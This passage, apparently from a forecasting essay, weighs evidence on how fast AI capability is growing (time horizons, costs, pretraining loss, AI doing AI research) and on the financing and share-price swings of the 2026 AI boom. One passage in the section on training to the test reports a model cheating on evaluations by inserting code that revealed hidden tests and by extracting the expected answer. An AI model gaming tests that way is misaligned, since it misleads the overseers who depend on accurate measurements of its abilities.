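If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would reach about 90 hours, a little over two working weeks. After two years the figures would be about 2,700 and 290 hours, so the forecast soon depends mainly on which doubling time is used. By comparison, if the starting figure were 2.3 times too high, the faster trend would reach any given length only about four months later.

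The faster trend is recent, and part of it may be temporary. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024 this second stage used little computing power, so developers could increase the amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total computing power, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Longer tasks may also slow the training, because each attempt takes more time and yields only one result to learn from.

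METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its first half, so the lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence of where a ceiling might be. Forecasters can at least decide in advance what would count as a break in the trend. By late May 2027, the faster trend would reach about 86 hours and the slower one about 49. If the best model were still near 27 hours, both trends would have failed. Telling 49 hours from 86 would take much more precise measurements than those of early 2026.

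### Cheaper answers and better predictions

Epoch AI's cost measurements are closer to the data behind Wright's and Moore's laws. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

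The cost of reaching a newly achieved score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, whereas Moore's law would require a constant percentage decline. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. A reader objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price may come from subsidies rather than better technology.

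Customers may see much less than a 13-fold drop in price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated that posted prices, adjusted for model quality, fell by about half each year, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the amount of text grew faster than its price fell. These estimates are compatible with a 13-fold drop if many customers choose models that reason at length instead of the cheapest model that reaches last year's score. Zhu also found that dropping benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models but greatly changed the estimated price decline. The evidence that quality-adjusted prices fell is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

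Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For N words or word fragments, it is

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p

where p is the probability the model gave to each one that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, and argued that progress in prediction underlies most other progress in AI.

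*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right answer rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

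The steeper trend may be a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, forum commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power within a few months. That explanation fits the timing, and extending the steeper line for several years would be premature without ruling it out.

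Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives the loss curve for Anthropic's models. Loss can therefore miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gain, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Conversely, the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broad indices of benchmark scores, and METR's researchers suspect that models differ in how well they use extra reasoning, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

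### Training to the test

A rising score can mean that developers have trained for the test. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models reach the top scores, and test questions have turned up in the training data of many models. Models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes included code in its submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted the source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

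This objection doesn't apply to new mathematical proofs, because there was no existing answer to leak. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and had been open since 1991. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed within a day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that this proof also came with a Lean check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

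These results are stronger evidence against the charge of a first-step fallacy than SHRDLU's demonstrations could be, because experts had tried for decades to solve the same problems without AI. They are still selected successes. Nobody publishes a full list of the conjectures on which a model failed, so the proofs show what AI can do in mathematics at its best, but much less about how often it performs that well.

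### Checkable answers and ordinary work

Another advantage of mathematics and programming is that a computer can check the result, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in those two fields. METR has also begun to test judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

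AI models do worse on real work than on benchmark tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. Extending METR's measurements to September 2026 gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, while OpenAI's records of its own research tasks implied about 12 minutes.

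That gap is partly due to the 80% threshold. If one in four of the tasks researchers assign is impossible, perhaps because the idea is wrong or a file is missing, no model can reach 80% on tasks of any length. The 50% threshold is less sensitive to this. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their 50% horizon for this kind of work was therefore probably somewhat under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap is about a year of progress. Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to apply the 27-hour figure to office work, but it is weaker evidence that AI isn't improving at office work.

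### Ceilings and floors

A horizon at 50% success is also a poor measure of how often a model fails at easy things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions, the average fell to 86%. The paper argues that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do but hide its failures on easy questions.

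Random errors alone could produce a drop like this. A model that missed 3% of questions at random would get five in a row right only 86% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

On the curve METR fits, a model's time horizon can shrink sharply as the required success rate rises. If the curve's slope parameter s is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success has an 80% horizon of 6.75 hours and a 99% horizon of only 16 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require far more tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate. If they do, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours after about 6.6 doublings, or two years at the recent pace. High reliability would then arrive late, much as it did for robotaxis. The assumption of similar growth is fragile, though, because a few persistent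 weaknesses could hold down the 99% horizon while the 50% horizon kept rising.

### What a funding cut would do

Money affects AI capability mainly by buying compute, which developers use to train models, do experiments that lead to better methods, and run the finished models.

A rough estimate of how much a funding cut would slow AI progress requires the growth rates of training compute and of algorithmic efficiency. The first comes from *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024). For the second, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Multiplying this by 4.5, the midpoint of the compute range, gives nearly 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, the amount the old methods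 would have needed for the same results. Measured in doublings, about 59% of this growth came from more compute and 41% from better methods.

If compute stopped growing while methods kept improving at the same rate, progress might continue at about 41% of its former speed. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, so methods would probably improve more slowly too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that growth in the time horizon should be proportional to growth in compute. The table applies these assumptions to the current horizon of 27 hours.

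| Over the next year | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The recent trend continues | 3.6 months | About 270 hours |
| Compute grows 2.1-fold instead of 4.5-fold, and methods slow in proportion | 7.2 months | About 86 hours |
| Compute stops growing, but methods improve at the old rate | 8.8 months | About 69 hours |
| Compute and methods both stop improving | None | 27 hours |

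Whitfill and colleagues also applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute. The model projected some long delays, such as AI completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. Their data end in 2025, and their model assumes that AI cannot speed up research without more compute. If AI is doing so, the delay would be shorter.

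This is the same disagreement as between Wright's law and Moore's law. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend by date, as in Moore's law, also assumes that somebody will keep paying for more compute. Sarma and colleagues count trends in compute among the better inputs to AI forecasts because they follow from the economics of hardware, but these trends help only as long as the spending continues.

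### When AI does AI research

CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can speed up its own development. This is slightly too strong, since early steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better chips. But steam engines did not help anyone think of a better engine, and chip-design software applied methods that people had already worked out. No technology in the earlier booms could take over much of the research needed to improve it.

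The feedback loop between AI capability and research effort can accelerate or die out. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year, each doubling multiplies the research effort by 1.5, and each new doubling requires twice as much effort as the last because the easy discoveries are gone. The second doubling then takes 2/1.5 years, or 16 months, and progress slows. If each doubling required only 1.25 times as much effort as the last, the second would take ten months, the third a little over eight, and so on. Any number of doublings would then take less than six years in total. Capability cannot double without limit, so some other constraint would have to slow progress before then.

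METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence of acceleration so far. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Members of its team had not expected so large an effect, so the result is harder to dismiss as wishful thinking.

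A small experiment also found gains from a newer model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But the experiment covered only one task with an easily measured result, and newer models may help much less with choosing which research to pursue.

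The main doubt concerns compute. If AI makes part of a research project faster but the rest consists of waiting for experiments to run, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/k)

where w is the share of the work that AI accelerates and k is how many times faster that share becomes. If w is one half, even infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. A doubling that came entirely from AI would therefore mean that at least half the work can be sped up, but it would leave open whether the limit is just above 2 or closer to 20.

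In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the evidence made him expect AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, because models are already better at it than he had realized. It did less to make him expect a runaway acceleration afterward. A doubling without a bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that compute is the limit, but he always thought it more plausible that compute would become the limit later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, which researchers cannot build without more compute.

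Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress followed by a return to the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability, but only AI companies can currently measure it well.

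## Spending, revenue and use in the present AI boom

AI developers can keep adding computing power only while someone pays for the chips and the buildings that house them. This spending is now comparable to that of the railway booms, and in the autumn of 2026 many investors began to doubt that they would get their money back.

### How large the boom is

An AI campus that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs roughly $41 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of such campuses in the United States by 2032. Building these and working on projects due after 2032 would require $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. That would be a larger share than America's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecom booms took.

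This is a projection, and Columbia Business School reported an earlier estimate of 2.8% by the same economist. Spending so far is lower. Capital spending by the largest builders of data centers, often called hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion by 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to top $800 billion in 2026. That would be roughly 2.5% of US GDP, though some of the money goes to foreign sites or to things other than AI.

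Estimates also differ because economists have to infer how much of a country's investment is for AI. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) takes official figures for data center construction and assumes that the equipment inside costs three times as much. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a smaller campus needs $5.6 billion of equipment and a $2.2 billion building, a ratio of about 2.5. Epoch AI instead counts construction, networking equipment and any computer spending above its earlier trend. A 10% difference between two estimates may therefore come entirely from the method.

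| Boom | Investment as a share of GDP | Main source of money | How long the assets last |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 5% in 1844, 13% in 1847 | Shareholders | Decades |
| US railways, around 1870 | 2–3%, with a peak of nearly 5% | Bonds | Decades |
| US long-distance fiber, late 1990s | About 1% of one year's GDP in total | Shares and debt | Decades |
| US AI data centers, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63% a year on average | Company profits and a growing amount of debt | A few years for chips, decades for buildings |

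The figure of 2–3% for American railways comes from Ahamed (2026). By this measure the AI boom is among the largest on record, but Britain's Railway Mania was much larger at its height.

### How much of the money is borrowed

The hyperscalers paid for most of their early AI spending out of profits. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, their capital spending will exceed their cash from operations for the first time in 2026. Lichtenberg reports in *There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says* (2026) that Google's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, has already turned negative for the first time.

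Estimates of the borrowed share of investment range from about a fifth to more than a third. In June the research firm Exponential View expected hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies to invest about $850 billion this year, with almost $160 billion (19%) coming from new debt, according to *Weekly Data Centre News* (2026). In November the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers alone would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If all of that paid for this year's investment, it would cover about 36% of the $850 billion. Bonds paid for more than three-quarters of American railway construction before 1873, so AI still depends much less on debt than the railways did.

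Bonds are only part of what the companies owe. A technology company can set up a separate company that borrows money, builds a data center and leases it to the technology company. The debt belongs to the separate company, but its lenders rely on the technology company to pay the rent, and sometimes the technology company has also guaranteed the debt. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of this kind at more than $4 trillion. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread.

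Lenders have become more cautious about weaker borrowers. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, pays about 7% interest on 96% of its debt because most of its customers have excellent credit. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that buyers of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. On $1 billion of debt, that raises the yearly interest from $70 million to at least $150 million without increasing what the chips earn.

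### How a circular deal works

In circular financing, a supplier helps to finance its own customer. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* gives the example of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and OpenAI. Under a plan announced in 2025, Nvidia would invest $100 billion in OpenAI and supply chips for its data centers. With invented installments and Van Nieuwerburgh's costs, the money would move like this:

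1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for some of OpenAI's shares.
2. OpenAI puts the $10 billion toward a one-gigawatt campus. The campus costs $41 billion, including about $28 billion for computing equipment, much of it from Nvidia.
3. Nvidia records its chip sales as revenue, which supports its own share price and makes it easier to invest in other customers.
4. Lenders and other investors provide the remaining $31 billion, expecting OpenAI's customers to pay enough to cover it.

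Nvidia is providing only about a quarter of the money for the campus, so the deal is not simply Nvidia buying its own chips. If OpenAI's customers pay, everyone can profit, much as a carmaker can profit by lending to people who buy its cars. If OpenAI's customers don't pay, Nvidia loses future orders and its OpenAI shares lose value. Telecom suppliers took the same risk in the dot-com years, when they lent money to customers who bought their equipment.

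In its October report on financial stability, the International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023 (summarized in Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The deals provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for commitments of $1.4 trillion in future revenue, or about 68 cents of financing for every dollar of promised revenue. These promises are therefore weaker evidence of demand than payments from people and firms outside the AI industry.

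### Revenue against yearly cost

In June, Exponential View estimated generative AI revenue outside China at about $175 billion a year, after removing payments double-counted along the supply chain. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that revenue was growing by about 200% a year, roughly three times as fast as in any earlier shift to a new computing platform.

By late November, Warren and Gildea estimated that AI infrastructure revenue covered 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers in service. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years. That growth would multiply revenue by about 2.7 over the two years, which implies that yearly costs would rise to nearly four times their present level. Companies can still cancel orders for undelivered chips, which would reduce the growth they need.

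A growth rate of 64% may be hard to reach, even though it is much lower than 200%, because a bigger industry has to find far more new customers to grow at the same rate. British railway investors also expected one large rise in revenue to follow another. OpenAI is already behind its own revenue targets for the last quarter of 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

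Lower prices alone are unlikely to produce enough growth. Wallstreetcn reports that when AI companies cut prices by 10%, customers typically use 12% to 18% more, which raises revenue by 0.8% to 6.2% (0.9 × 1.12 to 0.9 × 1.18). The price of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) has fallen from about $17 in 2023 to $2. At those rates, the whole fall would have multiplied revenue by only 1.2 to 3.4, while revenue has recently been tripling every year. Most of the growth must have come from something else, probably better models and new uses for them.

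Other ways of counting costs make the boom look less healthy. According to Bloomberg News in *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (2026), Exponential View compared $25 billion of revenue with $21 billion of depreciation for the first quarter of 2026. Depreciation spreads the price of an asset over its expected life. Revenue was 119% of depreciation, but depreciation leaves out electricity, staff and interest, so a company whose revenue only just covers it is losing money.

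Revenue looks weaker when compared with everything spent so far. Exponential View expected cumulative AI investment to reach about $2 trillion by the end of 2026, and revenue of $175 billion a year is about 9% of that. Britain's new railways brought in 2.5% to 5% of their construction cost each year, so AI is doing better on this measure, but railway owners did not have to replace most of what they had built within a few years. Exponential View also expected depreciation of about $111 billion for 2026, less than 6% of cumulative investment. That would be far too low if all the equipment were already in use, but much of it was probably still under construction or outside the depreciation count.

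Some forecasters think the planned investment cannot pay off. The economist Storm argues that revenue will not grow enough to justify the $5 trillion of data centers planned between 2026 and 2030, and that the cost of running the models keeps rising faster than revenue. The author Edward Conard reports that Allianz Research found a gap of nearly 46% between the growth of AI investment and the growth of sales, compared with 32% in the telecom bust of 2001. Exponential View reports that revenue is growing faster than investment, so Allianz must be using a different measure of sales or a different period.

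These pessimistic estimates are compatible with the 143%, because data centers that already run can earn more than they cost while the next ones lose money. Estimates like the 143% are the right ones for judging whether the industry is viable today, but a lender deciding whether to finance a campus due in 2028 should use the pessimistic ones.

### How long the chips last

The yearly cost of a data center depends heavily on how soon its chips become obsolete. Storm thinks they could be obsolete within two or three years. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) describes chip leases of 24 to 36 months and lists fast replacement among the risks for lenders.

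Van Nieuwerburgh's smaller campus has $5.6 billion of computing equipment and $2.6 billion of buildings and power supply. If the equipment lasts six years and the rest lasts 20, yearly depreciation is $0.93 billion plus $0.13 billion, or $1.06 billion. If the equipment lasts only three years, the total rises to $2 billion. Revenue equal to 143% of yearly depreciation with six-year equipment would cover only 76% of it with three-year equipment.

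Owners of old chips may still find customers with less demanding tasks after newer chips arrive. An old chip is worth keeping as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Chips would therefore stay in use longer during a shortage of computing power and be retired sooner during a glut, when their owners would most need the revenue.

The AI boom would leave behind less valuable assets than earlier booms did, because its chips need replacing sooner. Companies that bought bankrupt fiber networks could use the cable for decades, and trains still run on routes that Parliament approved in the 1840s. If AI companies went bankrupt in 2027, researchers might get a few years of cheap computing, after which they would still have buildings and power lines but would need new chips.

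### The fall in AI shares

Different groups of AI shares fell at different times in 2026. According to the strategist Dhaval Joshi, whom Lichtenberg interviewed, software shares had already risen and crashed by August, and the boom in chip shares was starting to reverse. Joshi calls this a rolling sequence of bubbles, in which investors keep changing their minds about who will profit from AI. Nvidia's shares nevertheless reached a record high on October 6.

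Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% from their peak by November 20, including a 14% drop that day, as Bomey reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). The Nasdaq fell 17.9% over the same weeks. Nvidia's shares would have to rise about 90% to return to their peak.

Much of the bad news had little to do with how well AI worked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500, a broad index of large US companies, fell 4.4% in early November after voters backed limits on data centers. Bomey also lists tighter credit, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, an investigation of the company's accounting and possible new limits on chip exports. Nvidia had just reported strong earnings and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. Investors did worry about whether AI would produce enough profit and productivity to justify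 its cost, but this worry was about money and use rather than how well AI worked.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 19, in the largest such offering ever. The shares reached $115.10 that afternoon and closed at $88.91 the next day. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to *Fortune*. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) describes an earlier partial recovery in AI shares, but Nvidia was down another 8.1% on December 4. Investors in a chip supplier and in a model developer could therefore get very different returns from the same technology in the same month.

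### Capability rose while prices fell

While Nvidia was losing nearly half its value, AI models proved the local smoothing conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and METR reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours. The Bank of England's November report describes repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn, and notes that leading models had continued to become more capable since July. A forecaster who used share prices to measure AI progress would have got its direction wrong.

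This is a clear example of price and capability diverging, but it covers only about six weeks. It gives little evidence about how years of low funding would affect capability, because a funding cut takes time to affect the models. Developers trained the models of late 2026 on chips they had ordered well before October. Data centers under construction already have funding, and CoreWeave still pays 7% on most of its existing debt. If lenders refuse to finance a campus today, the refusal will affect models only after the campus would have opened, because developers won't be able to train them there.

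Construction spending also lagged share prices in Britain's Railway Mania, rising for two years after shares peaked in 1845. Someone looking at the building sites in 1846 could have wrongly concluded that the fall in share prices had not harmed railway building.

AI companies have not yet cut spending sharply. The Bank of England expects their financing needs to increase in 2027, while Joshi thinks spending will peak between late 2026 and the middle of 2027. A forecaster who wants early warning of slower progress should therefore watch canceled chip orders and delayed data centers more closely than share prices. If chip orders fell sharply and capability still grew at the recent rate two years later, that would be much stronger evidence that progress can continue through a crash.

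### How quickly people and firms have taken up AI

Ahamed writes that people have adopted large language models faster than almost any other major innovation of the past century. In 2023 the AI industry took about 180 days to bring in $1 billion in revenue, and it now takes about two days, according to Wallstreetcn. Customers' token use has risen about 14-fold in a year.

Token counts overstate the growth in use, however. A model that reasons at length may write thousands of tokens to answer a question that an older model answered in 50. An agent working on its own can use more tokens in an hour than an office full of people typing questions. If a company's token use rises 14-fold, its staff may be relying on AI for many more tasks, or a few programmers may have started running agents overnight.

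Surveys of individual users show why early adoption could be so fast without changing the economy much. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, it would save about 0.1% to 0.9% of all work hours. Use has grown since, so those figures are too low for 2026, but the same calculation applies.

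Studies of particular jobs have found clear gains. An essay in *New Left Review* says the limited field evidence shows meaningful improvements in writing, coding and customer service, after an initial period in which firms pay to learn how to use the technology. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and that less experienced agents gained most. If jobs like these made up 2% of all work, a 15% gain would raise national productivity by only 0.3%. That increase would be very hard to find in national statistics, because productivity growth often varies by more from one year to the next.

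### Electricity in factories

The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation for such delays in his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*. People at the time were puzzled that computers had spread through offices without an obvious rise in productivity. David pointed out that electricity had been just as slow to transform factories.

A factory in the 1880s usually ran on one large steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and owners often built upward to keep the shafts short. When factories first adopted electricity, many simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little about how the work was done.

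The larger gains came when engineers put a separate motor on each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use cheaper single-story buildings. But this required redesigning the factory, and few owners wanted to tear down a building that still made money. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and only about half by the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity rose sharply.

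The parallel with AI is strongest where a firm has to change how it works. A bank that gives every loan officer a chatbot is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. The bank may gain more by redesigning its approval process around AI, but first it has to retrain people, connect old records and decide who is responsible for mistakes. AI is easier to start using than electricity was, because most offices already have computers and internet connections. A firm can start using a new model the day it comes out, without waiting for a building to wear out.

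### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI, which they call a "normal" technology, important but normal in the way electricity and the internet are. They mean that AI will change the economy over decades, at a speed set by people and institutions, even if its capabilities improve quickly. Firms have to find useful products, workers have to learn them, and hospitals, courts and banks have to be sure that mistakes are rare enough. Waymo's slow expansion from one city to the next fits this account well.

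Their view is mainly a forecast of adoption, so rapid progress on benchmarks does not refute it. But they also made some predictions about capability, including that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events. There is now evidence that AI has done better than people at forecasting geopolitics. If they have underestimated capability elsewhere, some barriers to adoption may be lower than they expected. For example, a firm may have little need to redesign its work around a model's weaknesses if the next model doesn't have them.

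The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argued in its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), that people often adopt chatbots without waiting for their institutions, and that even some doctors had begun to use them at work. Its more important objection is that AI can speed up its own development once it is useful inside a few AI companies, before it has spread through the whole economy. Staff at these companies understand AI, can change their methods quickly and don't need the regulatory approval a hospital would. METR's finding that AI was already accelerating research at Anthropic supports this objection. Electricity had no equivalent, because factory owners who refused to install motors slowed its effect on manufacturing, and power companies could not make up for this by using more electricity themselves.

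Later in 2025 members of both groups wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until developers built a strong form of AGI, which would not be normal if it arrived and came into use in the near future. They disagreed mainly about how soon that might happen. The history of electricity can help estimate how long an insurance company will take to reorganize its claims department around AI, but not how long researchers will take to build AGI.
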